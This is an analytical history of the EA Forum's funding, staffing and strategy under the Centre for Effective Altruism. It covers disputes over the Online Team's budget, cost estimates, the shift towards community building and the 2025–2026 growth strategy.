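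Nuño Sempere, who had written more than 100,000 words on the Forum and built his own simpler interface for reading it, replied to Phadke that October. He wrote that the Forum could be very valuable as a whole while the last $1.8 million spent on it achieved little. Phadke had defended the site's existence, which Sempere wasn't disputing. Elsewhere in the thread, Phadke had conceded part of the point when he guessed that the team was close to the limit of what technical improvements could do for a community of that size. Addison had also said that the team wouldn't accept double the funding.

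Sempere made the case at more length the same month in *Brief thoughts on CEA’s stewardship of the EA Forum*. He suggested going back to about one developer and one content person, which he thought would save more than $1 million a year. He put screenshots of the Frontpage from 2018 to 2023 side by side to show how much had accumulated on it. His model was Hacker News, a plain-looking technology forum with 5 million monthly users and three moderators. He guessed that a site like that would have done better for less money, and that the last $1.5 million spent had therefore made things worse.

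He admitted that he hadn't modelled this in depth, but he sketched a calculation that came out in CEA's favour. If the Forum had 500,000 visitors a year, and its improvements led 1% of them to stay involved in effective altruism, that would be 5,000 people, worth $50 million at $10,000 each. Sempere didn't believe the 1%, because he thought that effects people put at 1% are often 0.01%. At that rate, the improvements would be worth only $500,000. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on a number that neither he nor CEA had measured. The Hacker News comparison doesn't help much either, because it shows that a busy site can manage with few moderators, and moderators were only about 1% of the Online Team's costs.

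### The argument over West's estimates

CEA's fundraising post reopened the dispute a few weeks later. West gave three examples of where new donations might go: an organiser in Boston ($110,000), travel grants for conference attendees ($295,000) and the Forum, for which he gave no amount but promised a separate post. He also linked to rough estimates comparing CEA's work with grants from EA Funds. By one estimate, producing the Digest was more cost-effective than a grant for writing summaries of posts. West warned that the fund would no longer have made that grant, and that CEA staff had done most of the modelling.

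Sempere accused West of "hiding the ask". The Online Team cost around $2 million, far more than the other two examples combined, and West's post didn't estimate whether it was worth the money. West answered that existing donors would continue to cover most of the Forum's costs, so only a small part of any new money would go there. He invited anyone who wanted to fund everything except the Forum to contact him.

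This didn't satisfy Sempere, who compared CEA to a government agency that responds to budget cuts by closing its most popular monument first. He argued that if the public paid for CEA's better projects, CEA could go on using Open Philanthropy's money for the weaker ones. He didn't think anybody was doing this deliberately; he thought managers find it hard to let people go. He said he would change his mind if CEA had no more staff, or no bigger a budget, than before FTX. According to the figures he got back, CEA had cut its spending since 2022, but it still had 37 core staff, compared with 24 on a like-for-like count at the end of 2021, and was spending several times as much as it had then.

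West was right about where the next donation would go, and Sempere had no evidence that CEA was protecting weak projects. But Sempere was right about the estimates. The Digest took about six hours of work a week at $38 an hour, or roughly $12,000 a year. Showing that this is good value is almost no evidence that a team costing $2 million is too. Sempere also had a good answer to West's point about needing a wider range of donors. The Forum could host criticism just as well on $500,000 a year, and a smaller budget would presumably be easier to raise from people other than Open Philanthropy.

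### What one more engineer is worth

Cheng replied to Sempere's essay a year after he published it, saying she had enjoyed it and didn't find it harsh. Her main correction was that $2 million had been the team's highest budget ever, when the team was unusually large, and that a team of six and a budget of $1.6 million were more typical. She first gave the team's peak size as eight people, then remembered two months later that it had been ten.

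She agreed with Sempere that what matters is the value of the last dollar, which she took to be spent on a software engineer's salary. The team had tried to estimate what such an engineer adds by listing a year's engineering work, estimating how much good each piece had done that wouldn't have happened otherwise, and crediting a share of the total to the last engineer hired. The model had more than 100 inputs, and even the low end of its 90% confidence interval was high enough to justify the salary.

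The team didn't publish the model, so nobody outside CEA can check it. Cheng acknowledged that colleagues who had tried to find faults in it didn't all agree with the current version. She hoped to publish more, but said that removing the private information would take a lot of time and that, by default, the team's own accounting treated her writing as worth nothing. Will Aldred thought this was a mistake. He divided a rough estimate of the Forum's yearly value, $10 million, by 100,000 karma to get $100 per point, and suggested that a thoughtful comment from her was worth about $1,000 and a post about $5,000. Cheng accepted that her writing was worth more than nothing.

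Even if the model was right, an estimate for one engineer doesn't settle Sempere's question, which was whether the team should have two people instead of six or eight. Cheng also seems to have quickly become less optimistic about engineering. Three months later, in *What are we doing about the EA Forum*, she was more pessimistic about technical work than about content, and had already moved the team's effort towards content.

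The 2025 cuts tested the argument better than any of the estimates did. By June, the Forum had one full-time equivalent (FTE) of engineering and 0.75 FTE of content work, almost exactly what Sempere had recommended, plus some management and design. In her farewell post, Cheng listed among the team's achievements that engagement had stopped falling while the Forum's staffing fell from about 5 FTE to about 2. She had also been surprised by how little the team's technical work had helped engagement, even when an improvement had seemed certain to work.

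That is good evidence that several of the engineers weren't needed to keep people on the site, at least in the short run. It is weaker evidence for Sempere's claim that the spending made the Forum worse. The smaller team was running software that the larger one had built, and it also spent more of its time on authors and events. Engagement hours also don't measure the quality of the discussions, which was Cheng's main worry by 2026.

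## How the leaders' aims for the Forum changed

### More reading by committed users

In its plans for 2021, the Centre for Effective Altruism divided its work into recruiting students, keeping experienced members involved and reducing risks to the movement. The Forum belonged mostly to the second area. CEA thought that people who kept learning and stayed in touch with one another could change their priorities later and help newcomers. It therefore wanted to double the hours of Forum content that highly engaged users viewed per day, and to have the Forum send someone to a group, an event or a one-to-one conversation every two days on average.

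Most of the work was editorial. Besides Gertler's usual editing, staff ran a creative writing contest and copied hundreds of older articles from other organisations onto the site, where people could search for them.

According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Forum engagement doubled in the last year* (2021), engagement hours rose by 100.2% in the year to 1 October 2021, almost exactly the target. CEA didn't specify whether it counted only highly engaged users, as in the original goal, or everyone. Monthly logged-in users rose from 727 in October 2019 to 1,140 in October 2020 and 1,954 in October 2021. Users increased by 71% in the final year while hours doubled, so the average user probably spent more time on the site too.

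A bigger engineering team can't explain much of this. CEA estimated that hours had already grown by about 90% the year before, when Addison was the only developer. The two engineers who joined him in 2021, including Cheng, had barely started when the team hit its target.

### Software under West and Addison

In March 2021, West advertised for an engineer to help turn the Forum into a "unified online platform" for the movement. He described three problems and proposed building something to solve each. New visitors had trouble finding introductory material, so the site would offer courses. Readers often didn't go on to find a job or pledge money, so it would have features for events, groups and personal profiles. The Forum also had less cutting-edge discussion than CEA wanted, so the engineer would test ways to attract readers, improve the culture and make posting easier.

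CEA then looked for a product manager. Its *Expression of Interest* raised the concern that people followed a link to one article, read it and left, and proposed a redesign that would show them related articles and job advertisements. By the time of a later advertisement, *Product Manager*, the site had drawn so many people that even the most dedicated users couldn't keep up with everything on it.

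In the 2023 question thread, Lizka listed four engineers, including Addison, and only herself on the content side. Cheng later wrote that the team had felt like a typical software team, which judged itself by monthly users, clicks and time on the site. She had spent most of her time on features such as pages for local groups, which were outside the Forum's main use of reading and writing posts.

Usage rose and fell sharply in these years, mostly because of outside events. The number of monthly logged-in users peaked at 5,509 in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, after heavy publicity for *What We Owe the Future*, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill about our obligations to future generations. By November 2024 it had fallen 35%, to 3,561. Hours spent on the Forum dropped sooner. A user who studied CEA's public dashboard in mid-2023 found that hours were already back to roughly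 their April 2022 level.

CEA wasn't trying to bring in more people at that point. It wrote in its mid-2023 update that newcomers were probably already arriving at a healthy rate or faster, and that it wanted to make that growth go well. Cheng acknowledged that the decline might just be a correction, since people used the Forum more at the end of 2024 than in early 2022. She was worried anyway, partly because she didn't think the discussions were good enough.

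### Cheng's argument for community building

When Cheng took charge of the Forum in August 2024, she wasn't sure that CEA should go on working on it. In *What are we doing about the EA Forum*, she tried not to assume that the site was valuable. She started from the aim of doing good and checked whether work on the Forum followed. Her argument went roughly like this:

1. Effective altruism's influence on the world will be good overall from now on. This was her baseline assumption, and she didn't argue for it.
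2. The team's members want to do the most good they can. Since they work at CEA, she considered only ways of doing good that support effective altruism.
3. For the movement to reach its potential, it has to gain members or influence and keep making intellectual progress, while staying true to its principles.
4. A central online space is a strong bet for making that happen.
5. The Forum is the closest thing to such a space, and it's easier to improve an existing site than to build a new one.
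6. Any central space will come to represent effective altruism to a lot of people, and so will affect what the movement becomes.

She concluded that the team's highest priority should be a strong community on the Forum, by which she meant mainly the people who write there. The site also helps people find jobs and choose charities, but she thought few people visit for those reasons, and that without good writers, few readers would see the job advertisements.

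Cheng admitted that the fourth premise needed a lot more defence. Her best argument for it was that a public site creates common knowledge, meaning that people learn something and also know that others in the movement have learned it. Local groups can't easily do that. She also cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of highly engaged respondents said the online community had been important in getting them involved. But that result is about online activity in general and doesn't show that the activity should be in one place.

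A few months later, a user made a better case, writing that for 20 years isolated people interested in these ideas had found one another in one or two places online, first a site called Felicifia and then the Forum, and that some had become researchers. Another user thought CEA should support several platforms because a single community puts some people off.

Cheng herself pointed out that the fifth premise is weaker than it looks. She wouldn't be confident in choosing the Forum if it, the effective altruism subreddit and effective altruism Twitter all started today with no users. Her case for the site therefore depends heavily on its existing users.

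The team started spending more time meeting strong contributors, planning events, teaching people to write for the Forum and promoting good posts elsewhere. Tremlett and his colleagues republished more posts from outside blogs, with permission. He had feared this would bring good articles but poor conversations, and was surprised by how willing the authors were to answer comments. Cheng put aside a mobile app, personalised job recommendations and improvements to the wiki.

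### Do outside events explain everything?

For most of her time as an engineer, Cheng had believed that outside events caused nearly all changes in usage, apart from spikes around drama, and she had rounded their share up to 100%. This had let her feel that her work was worthwhile even while usage fell.

Conversations with Will Howard, one of the engineers, changed her mind. She thought, but wasn't certain, that traffic to 80,000 Hours was still growing. That site links to Forum posts, so the Forum should have benefited. Instead, usage had fallen, and she thought the discussions had become less valuable too. She now suspected that the main problem was the quality of the posts and how people felt about the site, and that the number of visitors mattered less.

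Users instead compared the Forum with EA Global, CEA's main conference, where applications had fallen by 42% between 2022 and 2024, a little more than the Forum's drop in monthly users. Another user added that the Forum is for people already in the movement, while 80,000 Hours reaches a much wider audience, so a shrinking movement would hurt the Forum first. Cheng replied that the events team had deliberately cut its spending, which complicated the comparison with EA Global.

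The users had the better explanation of the decline. But even if outside events caused most of it, the team could still have some influence, and Cheng thought that ignoring this possibility would be neglecting the team's duty. She described community building as a bet on a new hypothesis.

### What users disliked

The most popular complaint in the replies was about tone. The user titotal wrote that posting wasn't much fun, because the site expected posts to sound like academic papers and often punished jokes with downvotes. Others said they were intimidated by how long and well-researched the typical post was. One user defended the seriousness, citing Discord and Facebook groups where casual posts had gradually taken over and the founding members had left. Cheng wanted the Forum to be friendlier, but she would choose rigour if it couldn't be both fun and rigorous, and she thought its standards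 should be somewhat higher.

Several people missed seeing new ideas on the Forum. One said that the way to earn karma was to write ten pages defending something obvious, while half a page on a revolutionary idea would get nothing. As evidence, the user cited their own suggestion that somebody sue OpenAI for breaking its charter or becoming a for-profit company, which had received 4 karma, and a later one by someone else, which had received 173. Another user answered that the first suggestion was buried in a chain of replies, while the second was a "quick take", a short post that the site displays much more prominently. That probably explains much of the gap, though it also supports the complaint that presentation matters a great deal.

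A user also complained about organisations that posted an announcement, answered comments while it was on the Frontpage and then left. The user called these "drive-by" posts and said they broke the illusion of a community. Cheng agreed that they could discourage discussion, but said they also led people to jobs and donations. When she looked at the Frontpage, she didn't think there were too many. She preferred to get more posts from individuals rather than move the organisations elsewhere.

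It would be hard to satisfy all these people at once. Jason suggested they might need two spaces, one formal and one relaxed. Cheng thought the subreddit, Slack groups and Discord servers already provided the relaxed one.

### Three cheaper ways to run the site

In spring 2025 the team discussed ways to run the Forum for less money. Cheng published the options as an exercise, and she thought only the first one she listed was plausible.

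The first was to stop new engineering work, so that engineers would fix faults but add no features. Cheng thought the team could still improve the community through its content work, but she worried about falling behind Substack, which had become much more attractive to writers. Even moderation could suffer, because giving moderators some new powers would require code changes.

Under the second option, the Forum would become a bulletin board. Organisations would post their news, and staff would stop running events, seeking out authors, sorting posts and answering users' requests. They might even remove voting. Job postings and announcements would still be useful, but Cheng expected the best contributors to leave once nobody replied to them. Then fewer people would visit, and the site might fill fewer jobs even if it advertised more. Holding organisations to account in public would also become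 harder.

The third was to close the site and send everybody to the existing subreddit. This would save even the hosting costs, and Reddit has voting, long posts and probably fewer bugs. But CEA would lose control over the site's future. It would also lose separate votes for agreement and quality, custom events such as the Donation Election, and the ability to catch people voting from several accounts. Posts would have to compete with everything else on Reddit, where Cheng said she went for memes and drama and rarely read anything serious.

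Either of the last two options would have saved CEA about three salaries. Cheng rejected both because CEA might lose most of the Forum's value and be unable to recover it. Moving to a new platform was likely to lose many users.

Some users doubted that the site would turn into a bulletin board if staff left it alone. One asked whether the Forum had really had more content staff in the past, when it wasn't a bulletin board. Cheng thought it had always had a bit less than one full-time person working on content. She argued that the site had since become better known, and so more attractive to organisations with something to promote. Her guess is reasonable but untested, since CEA has never run the site without content staff.

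Vaintrob agreed with Cheng about the last two options and thought that even a temporary pause would probably kill the Forum. She also raised a problem that cost-cutting doesn't solve: people write for the site partly because they trust that someone will look after it, and nobody else can step in while CEA owns it. She wrote that if CEA's priorities might prevent the team from looking after the site properly, the team should start arranging to hand it to another group. Cheng replied that nobody at CEA wanted to close the Forum or cut moderation, but that the team now had to justify most of its work under CEA's overall strategy.

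### Growth returns as the goal

That strategy focused on growth. For 2025 and 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism decided to take more responsibility for the movement's direction, which it called stewardship, instead of mainly providing infrastructure and support. It had put growth aside in 2024 while it hired staff and cut costs, but now it wanted more people to use effective altruism's principles in their careers and donations. It also thought growth would show funders and the public that the movement was recovering from FTX's collapse.

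CEA didn't want to grow as fast as possible, and it named bad actors and damage to the community's culture among the risks. It was also wary of pursuing a metric at the expense of what it was meant to measure.

CEA aimed for growth of 7.5% to 10% at each level of involvement in 2025 and, by its own count, achieved 20% to 25%. Hardly any of this growth came from the Forum. The number of people who logged in during the year rose 1%, from 11,318 to 11,419, and the number who read at least 20 posts and wrote something fell slightly, from 1,809 to 1,798. The Online Team's other products grew much more. The number of subscribers who clicked links in the newsletter rose 18%, and the number of people who opened at least three listings on the Opportunities Board more than doubled.

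### Why the figures don't identify the right policy

The Forum's usage held steady in 2025 with less than half the earlier staff time, but it is unclear which policy deserves credit.

CEA's growth targets for 2025 can't have ended the decline in daily hours, which stopped in about the middle of October 2024, before the targets began. Cheng had started moving the team towards content after August, which fits the timing better. But the data would look the same if the long decline from the FTX peak had simply run its course, as it had to at some point.

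The steady usage figures for 2025 are even harder to interpret. That year the team ran events, promoted posts on other sites, republished blogs and changed the default settings to send users more notifications. CEA was also spending more on marketing, and attendance at EA Global rose by 28%. The Forum might have been falling behind a recovering movement, or doing well to hold steady while the movement shrank outside CEA's programmes. Nobody kept a group of users on the old arrangements for comparison, so the totals don't show which was the case.

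### The dispute over growth

Cheng had mixed feelings about growth when she left in July 2026. She was proud that her team had met all its growth goals for 2025, and she still thought getting more people to work on important problems could do a lot of good. But she divided effective altruism into two parts, finding out how to do the most good and doing it. Growth mostly helps with the second, and she wasn't convinced that the first was healthy.

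She was more certain that growth was the wrong goal for the Forum at that time. Drama brought the most engagement and the worst comment sections, so a team pursuing engagement would have a reason to welcome its worst discussions. The stricter filter she wanted for new users' posts would also make any target for more users harder to meet, at least at first. She would have preferred a smaller, healthier community. Her plan to rely on a small group of strong writers hadn't fitted CEA's goals.

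In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli (2026), who had worked at CEA from 2016 to 2021 and later for one of its grantmaking funds, criticised CEA more broadly. The main objection was that CEA moved people through a "funnel" towards careers it had already judged to be valuable, so that "How can I do the most good?" was no longer an open question. hbesceli argued that people who accept the principles but not the usual conclusions tend to drift away, and that recruiting faster makes this worse.

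The best evidence came from hbesceli's own job managing CEA's grants to local organisers between 2018 and 2021. hbesceli judged groups mainly by stories of members who found potentially high-impact roles. Many organisers also gave career advice, so their funding could depend on what the people they advised decided to do. This is a serious conflict of interest, but hbesceli couldn't say how much harm it did, and it predates the 2025 strategy. hbesceli thought engagement targets, the kind CEA set for the Forum, were less distorting than career targets.

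hbesceli also claimed that effective altruism was dying as an intellectual project, and that few of the experienced people hbesceli knew still took part in the Forum. A long-standing member disagreed. In this member's experience, such people had stopped using the Forum and going to local groups, but they still worked on important problems, gave money and discussed how to do good with one another. They also had less time for open-ended debate if very powerful AI was coming soon.

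CEA's results show that it can attract more people, which many had doubted after FTX. They don't show whether those people think more freely or better once they arrive, which was hbesceli's question. Cheng's narrower objection is more convincing, because the conflict between growing the Forum and tightening its standards is easy to see. So far, though, the growth strategy seems to have hurt the Forum mainly by diverting staff time to other products. A large influx of newcomers is unlikely to have been the problem, because the number of users has barely increased.

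### Tremlett and the search for a direction

In January 2026, Tremlett and Cheng asked users for ideas and whether the Forum should grow at all (*What do you want to see from the Forum team this year?*). The user titotal wanted more experts from outside the movement. Another user missed the warmth of the recent donation discussions, and a third proposed a thread for people to explain how they had changed their minds. Someone had asked for more unserious posts to make newcomers feel welcome, but withdrew the request after seeing how much poor AI-generated writing was appearing.

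The two of them spent their Forum time that year on the directions they found most promising, which did not include growth. Cheng thought a site for discussing ideas fitted badly into an organisation that measured its success by careers. The posts on Tremlett's profile give a fair picture of what they worked on instead of growth. In March he ran a debate week on what human-level AI would mean for animals. Over the summer he organised a competition for critiques of arguments about cluelessness, the worry that we can't predict the long-term effects of our actions well enough to know which ones are good.

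Tremlett has since written that the team has more freedom to follow a strategy in which growth isn't the Forum's main aim. His best guess at a replacement measure was "mind changes", and he promised more precise metrics later. The site already has some tools for measuring these, including a reaction for comments that changed a reader's mind and the sliders used in debate weeks. Counting mind changes would be closer to the Forum's purpose than counting hours, but it would still be imperfect, since people can change their minds for bad reasons and a good argument can rightly confirm what someone already believed.

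Tremlett also wanted the Forum to be a place where people have crucial conversations and make decisions. When a user asked whether he had encouraged decision-makers to write there instead of in private documents, he said he had, and that some of the best posts had come from such requests, but that he didn't have time to make many more. Cheng worried that Tremlett couldn't get far without more staff and advised him to spend his limited time on community building. Tremlett agreed that another hire would help and hoped CEA would recruit a second content manager fairly soon. He doesn't appear to have published a full account of the new direction by the end of August.

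Cheng expected CEA's strategy from 2027 to give more attention to how people work out what does the most good, which would help him. But CEA's advertisement for a Head of Digital Product, the vacant post above his, suggests a different priority. CEA wanted someone who would make the Forum and its other digital products drive "meaningful community growth".
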